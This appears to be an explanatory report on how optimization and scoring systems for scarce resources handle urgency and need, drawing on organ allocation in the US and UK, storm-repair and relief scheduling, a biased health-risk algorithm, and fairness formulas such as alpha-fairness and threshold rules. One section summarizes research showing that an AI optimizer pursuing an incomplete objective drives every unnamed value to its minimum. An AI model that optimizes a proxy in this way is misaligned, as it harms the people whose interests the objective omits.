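# What optimization systems lose when social priority is missing from the objective

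## What is an allocation objective, and what counts as social priority?

An allocation objective is the quantity that an allocator tries to maximize or minimize when distributing a scarce resource. The allocator may be a computer program, a committee or a dispatcher with a rule of thumb, and the resource may be a donor lung, a truckload of food or an hour of an electrician's time. Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that studies such decisions, has usually used total benefit or total cost as the objective. Social priority is the extra claim that some people have on a resource because of urgency, need or another reason that a society accepts. A program that maximizes a total accounts for such a claim only if someone has written it into the mathematics.

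### The parts of an allocation problem

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) sets out the problem in a form that much of the field shares. Each party, whether a person, a town or a hospital, receives some utility, a number for how much it gains. A social welfare function combines all the utilities into a single number, which is the objective. Constraints are the conditions that every allowed solution must meet, such as a limit on crew hours, a budget, or the rule that a lung can go to only one patient. An allocation that meets all of them is feasible, and the optimizer looks for the feasible allocation with the best objective value. If the social welfare function is just the sum of the utilities, the objective measures only efficiency, and ten units of gain count the same whether they go to the person who has least or the person who has most.

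An optimization program will reduce any part of its objective if doing so increases the rest by more, but it will not break a constraint for any gain.

Designers must also choose how to measure utility. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) lists several measures: the quantity of the resource a person receives, the money it brings or saves, and, in health care, quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. Where each further unit helps less than the one before, as with food, the paper suggests a utility curve that flattens as the quantity grows.

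### Allocators at work

Organ matching shows how much the choice of weights can affect who is offered an organ first. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, supervised by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes the system adopted in 2023, which scores every candidate for each available lung and ranks the candidate with the most points first. Candidates receive up to 25 points based on their chance of surviving the next year without a transplant, and up to 25 more based on their expected survival over the five years after one. They can receive up to 15 points if their biology makes a compatible donor hard to find. Candidates under 18 receive 20 points, and those who have previously donated an organ receive 5. The remaining 10 points depend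 on the distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's, with shorter distances scoring higher.

The OPTN's board has since made an emergency decision to raise the distance item to 15 points and shrink all the others in proportion, so that each 25 became about 23.6. It wanted to reduce the number of lungs that go to patients out of the official order. Suppose two candidates differ only in danger and distance. The one in more danger earns 80% of the waiting-list points but lives far away and earns 20% of the distance points, while the other earns 60% of each. Under the 2023 weights, the patient in more danger leads by 22 points to 21 on these two items. With the same percentages, the new weights put the nearer patient ahead by 23.2 to 21.9.

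Scheduling repair crews after a storm is an optimization problem. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) models a damaged electricity network in which each broken line needs a known number of crew-hours, only so many crew members are available in each period, and a crew that starts on a line stays until it is finished. In practice, utilities generally repair the high-voltage backbone first and then go where they can restore a large load quickly, with early attention to hospitals, water plants and emergency services. Small or isolated communities can wait far longer. Mao and colleagues measure efficiency by the share of all demand that the network serves over the whole restoration, and a hamlet that has no power for a week hardly changes that figure. They therefore also track the average share of demand served at each connection point, which fully reflects the hamlet's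 outage.

The data used in an objective can also bias it. After a hurricane, officials in Florida often lack live information on who has power, so they rely on residents' repair requests. According to *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025), this tends to favor the communities that file the most requests, which are typically economically and socially advantaged.

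Relief routing, the planning of delivery trips after a disaster, uses mathematics developed for commercial trucking, where the objective is to minimize cost. *Models for relief routing* (Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik, 2012) points out that relief supplies should also arrive quickly, in sufficient quantity, and with equitable service to recipients. Speed can itself be defined in several ways. *A Two-Echelon Covering Tour Vehicle Routing Problem with Drones for Post-Disaster Relief* (2026) distinguishes between minimizing the latest arrival time, the average arrival time and the sum of arrival times. Suppose one plan reaches three villages after 1, 2 and 9 hours, and another reaches them after 4, 4 and 5. The first has the lower average arrival time (4 hours against 4.3), but the second reaches its last village sooner (5 hours against 9). Planning tools of this kind are in daily use. The World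 Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, has one named Optimus, which it describes as a way to find the most efficient and cost-effective means of reaching the people it serves.

A waiting list is a simple allocator that needs no optimizer. Its rule for who is next serves as its objective.

### Urgency, need, benefit and other claims

Urgency is how fast harm grows while a person waits, and need is how badly off the person is, or will be, without the resource, though people often use "urgent" and "needy" interchangeably. Davies (2023), in *Medical need and health need*, takes a similar distinction from the philosopher David Wiggins, who separates the amount of harm an unmet need will cause from the time left before the harm arrives. Solberg, Barra and colleagues (2023), in *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, give cases where the two differ. A finger damaged by cold may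 need immediate treatment to save it, but the condition is not grave. ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles, is very grave, but there is no short window in which treatment would save the patient. A clinic that ranks by urgency would treat the finger first, even though the patient with ALS has the greater need.

On their analysis, urgency also depends on what medicine can do. Stroke became more urgent, though arguably no more severe, once doctors had drugs that dissolve clots, because a fast response could now limit the damage.

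Expected benefit, the difference the resource would make, is also a separate consideration. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* (Herlitz, 2016) compares two fictional patients. Anna has a spinal injury that will leave her paralysed from the waist down unless she gets treatment, which would cure her completely. Ben has severe schizophrenia, cannot work and struggles to form relationships, and treatment would help him only a little. Herlitz gives Anna a shortfall from full health of 20 and a possible gain of 20, and Ben a shortfall of 50 and a possible gain of 5. Ranking the patients by need, in the sense of shortfall, would put Ben first, while ranking them by expected benefit would put Anna first.

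Herlitz uses "need" for a combination of shortfall and capacity to benefit. He keeps shortfall in the formula because a very ill person and a fairly healthy one may stand to gain the same amount, and the very ill person should still have the stronger claim. Solberg and colleagues point out an awkward result of including capacity to benefit: if need requires a treatment that works, a person in terrible pain that no treatment can relieve has no health care need. Combining the two measures also makes the ranking depend on how they are weighted. Adding the two numbers puts Ben ahead of Anna by 55 to 40, counting benefit twice ties them at 60, and counting it three times puts Anna ahead by 80 to 65.

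Herlitz then asks what it would mean for Anna and Ben to be equally needy. Charles has Anna's injury and a bruised shoulder, so his shortfall is 20.00001 and he is slightly needier than Anna. If Anna and Ben were equally needy, Charles would be needier than Ben, but it seems odd that a bruise could settle the comparison between paralysis and schizophrenia. Herlitz concludes that for some pairs of patients, neither is needier, and they are not equally needy either. One could object that there is a correct formula and we don't know it. Either way, a scoring system will rank Charles ahead of Ben or behind him, because a computer compares numbers to as many decimal places as it stores.

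Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, object that treating the sickest first overlooks who may be worse off later. They give the case of a single liver and two candidates, one acutely ill and the other healthier today but with a progressive liver disease that may leave her worse off when her own liver fails. Favouring the sicker candidate assumes that another liver will be available later, but when the shortage is permanent, saving the second candidate then means denying one to somebody else. They also argue that appealing to "medical need" does not avoid a moral choice: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Doctors can use biology to predict how a patient will do after a transplant, but how much that prediction should count is a moral judgment.

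Persad and colleagues examine eight allocation principles: lottery, first come first served, sickest first, youngest first, most lives saved, most life-years saved, usefulness to others, and reciprocity, which rewards past sacrifice such as organ donation. The lung score applies reciprocity by giving points to earlier donors. Persad and colleagues reject first come first served because it favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly and can queue without losing work or leaving children alone.

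The kidney transplant list in the United States shows why past disadvantage can itself be a reason for priority. Time waited counts heavily on the list, and a patient's waiting time can start when an estimate of kidney function falls low enough. Some formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test results, so some Black patients joined the list late. *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023), from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that has long run the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), reports that the OPTN prohibited such formulas in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to find the affected patients and apply for the lost time on their behalf. Two patients may have the same kidney function and outlook today, and only their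 histories show that one should be years further up the list.

HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received credit for extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. The policy's start was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates. The study compares rates before and after the change, so it cannot rule out every other cause, but a general rise in transplants would have appeared among the other candidates too.

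Most real systems mix these claims. Persad and colleagues found that the American points systems of 2009 relied mainly on waiting time for kidneys and heavily on present sickness for hearts. *Needs assessment in long-term care* describes a national white paper on public care under which priority rises with the severity of a person's condition and the expected benefit, and falls with the resources required. The white paper treats urgency as part of severity, so the frozen finger would count as somewhat more severe because it needs care within hours.

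### Two towns and 120 crew-hours

Suppose a storm has cut the power to two towns, and the repair service has 120 crew-hours. Town A has 100 households, and reconnecting each one takes 1 hour. Town B has 40 households that take 2 hours each because they are farther apart. A household in B that stays without power suffers three times the harm of one in A, perhaps because many people there depend on electric medical equipment. Reconnecting every household would take 180 hours, so some households will have to wait.

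If *a* and *b* are the numbers of households served in towns A and B, the constraints are *a* + 2*b* ≤ 120, *a* ≤ 100 and *b* ≤ 40. If the objective is the number of households served, *a* + *b*, an hour in A serves one household and an hour in B serves half of one, so the crews should finish A and spend the remaining 20 hours in B. If the objective is harm averted, *a* + 3*b*, an hour in A averts 1 unit of harm and an hour in B averts 1.5, so the crews should finish B, which takes 80 hours, and spend the remaining 40 in A.

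| Objective | Served in A | Served in B | Households served | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most households | 100 of 100 | 10 of 40 | 110 | 130 |
| Most harm averted | 40 of 100 | 40 of 40 | 80 | 160 |

Moving two crew-hours from A to B leaves two households in A without power and restores it to one in B. The head count falls by one and the harm averted rises by one. Thirty such moves turn the first plan into the second.

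The second plan, which gives priority to town B, restores power to 30 fewer households than the first plan's 110, a loss of 27%. A manager who reports to a regulator on customers restored will see that as wasteful. Measured by harm averted, the first plan is the wasteful one, because it forgoes 30 of 160 units, or 19%. Each plan is efficient by its own measure, so any claim that fairness reduces efficiency by some percentage depends on a prior decision about what to add up.

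The size of the multiplier also matters. B's households take twice as long to reconnect, so under the harm objective crews go there first only if harm in B is more than twice as great as in A. If it is one and a half times as great, the first plan is best under both objectives, and taking need into account doesn't change the decision.

The factor of three could also mean two different things. If it estimates how much more an outage harms people in B, the second plan is ordinary efficiency with a better measure of utility, and nobody in B gets special treatment. But suppose an outage hurts all households equally, and society counts harm in B three times over because B is poorer or was last in line after the previous storm. Then the three is a priority weight, a number that makes a gain to one person count for more than the same gain to another. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but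 an engineer or a doctor can help estimate harm, whereas a priority weight is a moral and political choice. Even Chen and Hooker, who want priority for those in greatest need, add that it should come "not at unlimited cost".

Anyone who wants an allocator to account for such claims still has three questions to answer. How can the objective or the constraints represent urgency and need? How much worse does doing so make other outcomes, and by whose measure? Who decides which claims count, and how much weight each one gets?

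## What goes wrong when need is missing from the objective?

In the storm example, the plan that reconnected the most households failed to prevent 30 of the 160 units of harm that crews could have prevented. The loss was no larger because the crews had only 120 hours available. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an optimizer pursues an incomplete objective for as long as it can. The paper is about artificial agents, but its model contains only goals, resources and trade-offs, so it can also describe a program that assigns hospital beds.

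### An objective that names only some of what matters

In the model, the state of the world consists of *L* numerical attributes, and a person's utility rises whenever any of them rises. Raising an attribute uses limited resources, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Because nobody can list everything they care about, the person writes an objective that names only *J* < *L* of the attributes, and the optimizer changes the world step by step to raise that objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that ranks posts care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they name revenue and engagement and leave out the other two.

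Their first theorem states that if the process settles at a final state, every unnamed attribute has fallen to its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that the optimizer could use to improve a named attribute. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

This does not prove that anyone is worse off, because the named attributes might be worth the sacrifice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives two conditions that guarantee harm. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact.) Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, because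 each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes. The second is that some unnamed attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, continued optimization can bring utility below any chosen level, whatever route the optimizer takes.

Such an objective can look good at first. Suppose a clinic divides 100 staff-hours a week between check-ups on its premises and home visits to people too ill to travel, and the value of each service is the square root of the hours it gets. The clinic starts with 4 hours of check-ups and 96 of home visits, for a total value of 2 + 9.8 = 11.8. Its managers then adopt hours of check-ups as their objective. As they move hours from home visits to check-ups, the total value rises to 14.1 at a 50–50 split. But the objective keeps rising until all 100 hours go to check-ups, when the total value is 10, lower than at the start.

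The example also shows a limit on the theorem. An outcome can be arbitrarily bad only if something can keep getting worse. Here, home visits cannot fall below zero hours, so the total cannot fall below 10.

Real allocators also break other assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the people left out. A repair schedule covers a fixed period and then ends. A named attribute can reach its ceiling. If the objective counted only the households in town A, crews would reconnect all 100 and have 20 hours left, which they could spend in town B without lowering the score. The objective also often partly includes need through something that rises and falls with it, as medical spending does with illness. Reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), were concerned about the result's relevance to real settings, according to the conference's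 meta-review of the paper. But the exchange argument still applies wherever an allocator can move resources from something the objective omits to something it names, because moving them improves the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the optimizer from changing anything the objective does not name. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the rule has to protect many things nobody has written down. The second is to rewrite the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that would currently add the most utility for the resources they use. This works if the optimizer lowers unnamed attributes only when doing so raises named ones, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They also prove that combining the two methods leads to the best feasible state.

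### A risk score trained on spending

Need can drop out of an objective when designers substitute something easier to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Programs of this kind affected millions of patients. This one used insurance records, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

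Scores and medical records from nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital made it possible to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile for the extra-help program. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a score that correctly predicted spending underestimated Black patients' need. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. If equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection, the figure would have been 46.5%.

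The researchers then kept the data the same but changed the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict total spending, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Counting conditions also introduces errors, since a condition appears in a record only after a doctor diagnoses it. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

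To make that improvement, somebody had to ask whether the predicted quantity was the one the hospitals cared about. The change required no new theory of fairness and no extra money for the program.

### A liver score that stops at five years

The United Kingdom's liver score did measure health, but only over a limited period. Until 2018, donor livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, traces the new approach to a working group that in November 2014 recommended ranking patients by expected benefit. The group wanted the ranking to combine a patient's need for a transplant with the good a particular liver would do. The new approach aims to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood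 and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

For most adults on the waiting list, the Transplant Benefit Score is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus their predicted survival over the same five years without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, so their scores are lower, and the score leaves out the decades they might live after the fifth year.

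In modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's liver transplant unit, patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were about equally ill on the standard severity scales, but the median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. Median predicted survival for the older group was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one, compared with 861 and 1,573 for the younger group. The score counts only days gained within five years, or 1,826 days, so a patient predicted to live 861 days without a transplant could score at most 965, even if the new liver were certain to last.

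If the typical younger patient would live another 30 years with a new liver and the typical older patient another 12, the transplant would add about 27.6 and 11.3 years, respectively, over their lifetimes. The median scores amount to 1.9 years for the younger patient and 3.6 for the older, which reverses the order.

The developers chose five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it pointed out that the limit would understate what younger people stood to gain, and that a long wait could also damage their careers and chances of having a family.

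The score does reflect need in one sense. Narayanan and colleagues argue that it mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant, because predicted survival after transplant hardly varies. In this report's terms, it captures urgency, at least where the harm is death. It leaves out years of life lost after the fifth year, and suffering that does not kill. Doctors typically diagnose primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, when patients are in their twenties or thirties, so these patients may have many such years to lose. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, includes an account from a patient who waited more than three years. By the second year, the patient was too ill to work or do more than nap on the sofa. Another patient had privately planned suicide in case life on the list got any worse. Such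 suffering does not raise the score unless it also changes predicted survival.

A different fault affected people with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) showed that the model predicted that cancer patients would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the developers built separate models for the two groups from separate data. For most of the first three years, the score rarely allocated a liver to a cancer patient. The authorities updated the calculation in October 2022 to correct this, but kept the five-year limit.

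Most of the public learned about the age problem from a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023. It followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who found out by accident that a score would decide her place in line. Her liver doctors knew little about how it worked and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling suggests the barrier was slightly less absolute, with many younger patients needing to be ill enough for high-urgency status, while some older ones could reach a competitive score before they were ill enough to qualify for the list.

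Defenders of the scheme stress that it reduced deaths. Raj Prasad, a transplant surgeon in Leeds, argued in *The Lancet* that because there are too few livers, any change in the rules helps one patient by harming another. The scheme also equalized death rates on the waiting list across ages, so moving livers back to younger patients could lead to more deaths among older patients. That is a serious argument against simply reversing the age effect, but it doesn't justify the five-year limit. The developers chose that limit because they lacked data, and it determines the trade-off between younger and older patients although no one argued for the result.

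NHS Blood and Transplant opened a review in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement on the draft report that September, backs its proposals for a needs-based score that could include quality of life, an appeals process, and an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable. By the end of the year the review was complete but the redesign had not been implemented. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe has criticized the scheme in print, as a co-author of the paper on implausible outputs. In December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant also changed its heart rules to give children much higher priority for adult donor hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

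### Why the performance figures looked fine

The makers of the American program designed it to predict spending, and it did that well. A check of its spending predictions would have found little wrong for Black or white patients. The gap appeared only when outsiders compared the scores with the patients' actual illnesses, which the program did not predict.

The liver scheme's managers had better measures, since deaths on the waiting list matter in themselves. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) compares the years before and after the change. Before the change, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival at 90 days and at one year after transplant has not changed significantly. The wide range makes it hard to credit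 the scheme with a large, steady improvement, but none of these figures would alarm a manager.

However, the gap in waiting times between younger and older patients widened after the scheme began. Before it, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. TechInformed, reporting figures from the BBC, gives the later gap as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another, both several times the old figure. The ninety-month review also contains some sign of the shift. The age mix of people receiving the livers that the score distributes changed significantly between periods (*p* = 0.00066), while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. This significance test cannot show which patients lost out, and equal waiting times were never among the scheme's goals.

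To notice the omission, Obermeyer and colleagues needed both scores and medical records, which few patients or hospitals would have had together, and the program was already in wide use by the time they published. The British patient group needed only a description of the formula to notice the omission there. It gave its warning three years before launch, eight years before the newspaper investigation and ten years before the review, so nobody can blame a lack of information in the British case.

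Narayanan and colleagues suggest that warnings like this get lost because public discussion of an algorithm tends to focus on its inputs, such as age or race, while the greater danger often lies in the target, the quantity it predicts. The liver scheme's public documents listed its inputs prominently. Removing race from the American program's inputs did not correct its target, which already reflected unequal care.

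Both systems could have been revised regularly, the remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. The liver scheme had a monitoring committee, was updated in 2022, and dropped one factor from its calculation in May 2023. But PSC Support, citing the draft review, complains that some agreed changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years. During that time the program went on ranking patients every time a liver became available. Revision was too slow here to limit the harm, because it has to happen faster than the harm builds up.

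### When the efficient choice already reaches the needy

Leaving need out of the objective does no harm if the objective still ranks people in order of need. If the households in town B stood close together and took half an hour each to reconnect, a simple head count would send the crews there first, even without considering the medical equipment. Adding a priority weight would then make the program more complex without changing the result.

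The liver scheme offers some support for this view. Before it launched, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated three ways of ranking patients: by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference. Ranking by the difference reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. For people close to death from liver failure, urgency and benefit largely coincide, because they have the most to gain within five years.

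But the overlap between a system's objective and need can hold for most people and fail for a particular group. Medical spending seemed a reasonable stand-in for need because it generally rises with illness, but it failed for patients who had less access to care. Predicted survival is a fair guide to need in liver failure and a poor one for a person whose constant itching makes sleep almost impossible. An average across all patients would hide both exceptions. Finding them requires comparing a separate measure of need, group by group, with the order in which the system serves people.

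The designers of the liver scheme anticipated part of this problem and set aside a share of livers for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions that justify a transplant but that the survival models handle badly. By October 2025 that share was 491 of 4,910 livers, or 10%. The score covers only livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, about a quarter of the transplants since 2018, go to individual centres, where doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its patients, and wants doctors to keep that discretion until a revised scheme has been shown not to disadvantage one group unfairly.

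## How can urgency and need be written into an optimization?

A designer can write need into the objective, into the constraints, or into a rule that divides the supply before it is allocated. The storm example shows how these options differ if each town counts as one party whose utility is the number of its households with power. There are 120 crew-hours available, and restoring power to a household takes 1 crew-hour in town A and 2 in town B. Ignoring the greater harm in B, the largest total comes from restoring power to 100 households in A and 10 in B.

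### Priority weights

The simplest change is to multiply B's households by a priority weight *w*, so the objective becomes *a* + *wb*. As with the harm multiplier, the plan changes only when *w* passes 2, and then it jumps to 40 and 40. At exactly 2, every plan between the old and new ones has the same score. No weight reliably produces a compromise such as 60 and 30, because with a fixed weight, B's last household counts as much as its first.

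A weight of this kind also requires someone to say in advance who deserves it. Some formulas instead give the weight to whoever turns out to be worst off. Chen and Hooker discuss one that adds 1 − λ times the total utility to λ times the smallest utility. In the storm example, the solution under this formula also jumps, from 100 and 10 to 40 and 40, as λ passes one half. Another formula gives the largest weight to the lowest utility, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on, so the designer has to justify as many weights as there are parties.

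A designer could instead add a measure of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has everything. λ then has to convert between households and a unitless number, and Chen and Hooker find it unclear what a given value of λ would mean. They also doubt that equality is the right target, since evening out wealth among millionaires can improve such a measure as much as helping the very poor.

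### The alpha-fair family

A compromise needs an objective in which each further household adds less as a town gets more of them. The alpha-fair family does this with a single number, α. The allocator maximizes

Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α),

or, when α = 1 and this formula would divide by zero, Σ log *u*ᵢ. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace the family to the economist Atkinson's work of 1970 and call α the inequality aversion parameter. At α = 0 the objective is the plain sum. At α = 1 it gives proportional fairness, the allocation from which no change brings a positive sum of percentage gains and losses. As α grows without limit, the result approaches max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible.

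Chen and Hooker show that under this formula, one more unit for a party with utility *u*ᵢ makes up for a loss of (*u*ⱼ/*u*ᵢ)^α units by a better-off party with utility *u*ⱼ. If A has 100 households with power and B has 10, then with α = 1 one more household in B is worth 10 in A. Crews can reconnect that household by giving up 2 in A, so they should move hours to B until A has twice as many households with power as B, at 60 and 30. With α = 2 the ratio is squared, so they should continue to about 50 and 35.

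| α | Served in A | Served in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | about 50 | about 35 | 85 |
| No limit (max-min) | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Below about 0.3, α has no effect here because each additional household in B means 2 fewer in A, and the exchange rate is less than 2 even at 100 and 10. Above that, the total falls as α rises, and Bertsimas and colleagues prove limits on how far it can fall.

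The results also depend on how the designer measures utility. Max-min on raw counts reconnects every household in B but only 40% of those in A, which people in A would be unlikely to consider equal treatment. If utility is the share of a town's households with power, max-min reconnects two-thirds of each town, about 67 households in A and 27 in B. Proportional fairness gives 60 and 30 by either measure, because dividing a town's utility by a constant only shifts its logarithm by a fixed amount.

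Proportional fairness is convenient when nobody can agree on a common scale. But Chen and Hooker object that one of its axioms arguably rules out the comparisons between people needed to judge fairness. They also note that the bargaining arguments for it rely on gains measured from a starting point, so an unfair start can lead to an unfair result.

Their main complaint about α is that it has no meaning outside the formula. A manager can see what α = 2 does to a particular plan, but has no independent reason to prefer it to 1.5.

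### Favouring the worst-off up to a set cost

A threshold rule replaces α with Δ, an amount in the same units as utility. Chen and Hooker describe a version for two parties that Williams and Cookson first proposed in 2000. If the gap between the parties is at least Δ, the score is the sum of their utilities, *u*₁ + *u*₂. If the gap is smaller, the score is twice the lower utility, plus Δ. Adding Δ prevents a sudden change in the score where the two formulas meet.

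In the storm example, the plan with 100 and 10 has a gap of 90, so it scores 110 for any Δ up to 90. The plan with 40 and 40 scores 80 + Δ. The equal plan wins once Δ is more than 30, the number of households by which its total falls short. With two parties, Δ is the largest loss in the total that society will accept in return for equality. A town council could debate how large that loss should be without knowing the mathematics. But the rule never chooses 60 and 30. When Δ increases, it switches directly from 100 and 10 to 40 and 40, as a fixed weight does.

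Hooker and Williams extended the rule to any number of parties in 2012. Every party whose utility is within Δ of the lowest is counted as having the lowest utility. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field's methods, also states that Δ can have a practical interpretation, while α does not. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (2024), which plans flights over cities, mainly uses a threshold rule for that reason.

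A flaw in the extension is that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one can lower the score. Suppose Δ is 3 and three people have utilities of 0, 2 and 5. Moving one unit from the third person to the second gives 0, 3 and 4, which most people would consider fairer, but the score falls from 8 to 7 because the second person's gain does not count. Chen and Hooker's own method maximizes a series of functions. The first sets the lowest utility, the second gives priority to the next lowest, and the series continues until the next person is more than Δ above the worst-off. In this example, the second function gives the fairer distribution a score of 7 and the original a score of 6. Some transfers from better-off to worse-off people can still lower the later scores.

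Chen and Hooker compared the two methods on a health budget covering 33 groups of patients, with utility measured in quality-adjusted life years. Kidney dialysis is expensive because patients need it indefinitely, but dialysis patients are the worst off without treatment. With Δ set to 2 years, the Hooker–Williams rule funded none of the 12 dialysis groups, while Chen and Hooker's method funded 11 of them, largely with money from heart bypass surgery. The costs and clinical data are outdated, and Chen and Hooker warn against treating the results as medical advice. The comparison weakens the claim that Δ is easy to interpret, since the two methods made nearly opposite decisions about dialysis with the same Δ.

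### Floors, quotas and time targets

A floor adds a constraint and leaves the objective unchanged, so nobody has to choose a weight. Suppose the regulator requires power for at least 25 households in B. The plan with the largest total then supplies 70 households in A and 25 in B, or 95 in all.

If the floor rises to 26, the crews need two more hours in B, so they leave out two households in A and the total falls to 94. The shadow price of a constraint is the change in the best achievable objective value when the constraint moves by one unit. Here it is one household, the net of two left out in A and one added in B. A regulator who knows this and sets the floor at exactly 25 must think the 25th household in B is worth at least two in A, and the 26th no more than two. The floor therefore implies a weight on households in B, even though nobody wrote one down.

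A floor of 10 or less has a shadow price of zero, because the crews would reach that many households anyway. Crew-hours have a shadow price too. Without the floor, A is finished and a 121st hour would reconnect half a household in B. With a floor of 25, the extra hour would go to A and reconnect one household. Software for linear problems usually reports shadow prices with the solution, so a planner can look up how much a higher floor would reduce the total number of reconnections.

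The hidden weight can change while the floor stays the same. Suppose the storm destroyed a bridge, and each household in B now takes 4 hours. The floor of 25 uses 100 hours and leaves 20 for A, so the crews serve 45 households, compared with 105 without the floor. Each household the floor adds in B now displaces four in A. With a priority weight of 3 instead of the floor, the crews would have gone back to finishing A first. If each household in B took 5 hours, no plan could satisfy the floor, and the software would report that the problem has no solution.

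A designer can limit this by letting the crews miss the floor but adding a penalty of 2 for each household short of 25. Each household in B then counts as 3 until the floor is met, 1 for the household itself and 2 for the avoided penalty. The crews would meet the floor after the ordinary storm and abandon it when the bridge is out.

A quota sets a minimum share instead of a minimum number. If at least a third of the households served must be in B, the best plan is to serve 60 in A and 30 in B, the same as under proportional fairness. But crews can also meet a quota by serving fewer households in A. If a flood cut off B completely, crews could not reconnect anyone in A without breaking the quota.

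Floors and quotas set how many people the crews serve, but not how soon, so they don't capture urgency. Suppose the 120 hours are spread evenly over three days. The crews can reconnect B's 40 households on the first two days and 40 in A on the third, or start with A and finish B on the third day. Both schedules serve 80 households, but in the second, some people in B who depend on medical equipment wait an extra day. A time target, such as power for all of B by the end of day two, rules out that schedule. However, missing a target by an hour counts the same as missing it by a week. The objective can instead include a cost that grows with every hour of waiting. Relief planners do this with deprivation cost, a money value on the suffering caused by going without a good for a given time.

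### Strict tiers

Under strict tiers, everyone in the top tier comes before anyone in the next, which is equivalent to giving the higher tier unlimited weight. With B in the top tier, the plan repairs 40 households in A and 40 in B, but A gets repairs only because B is small. If B had 60 households, its repairs would take all 120 hours and A would get nothing.

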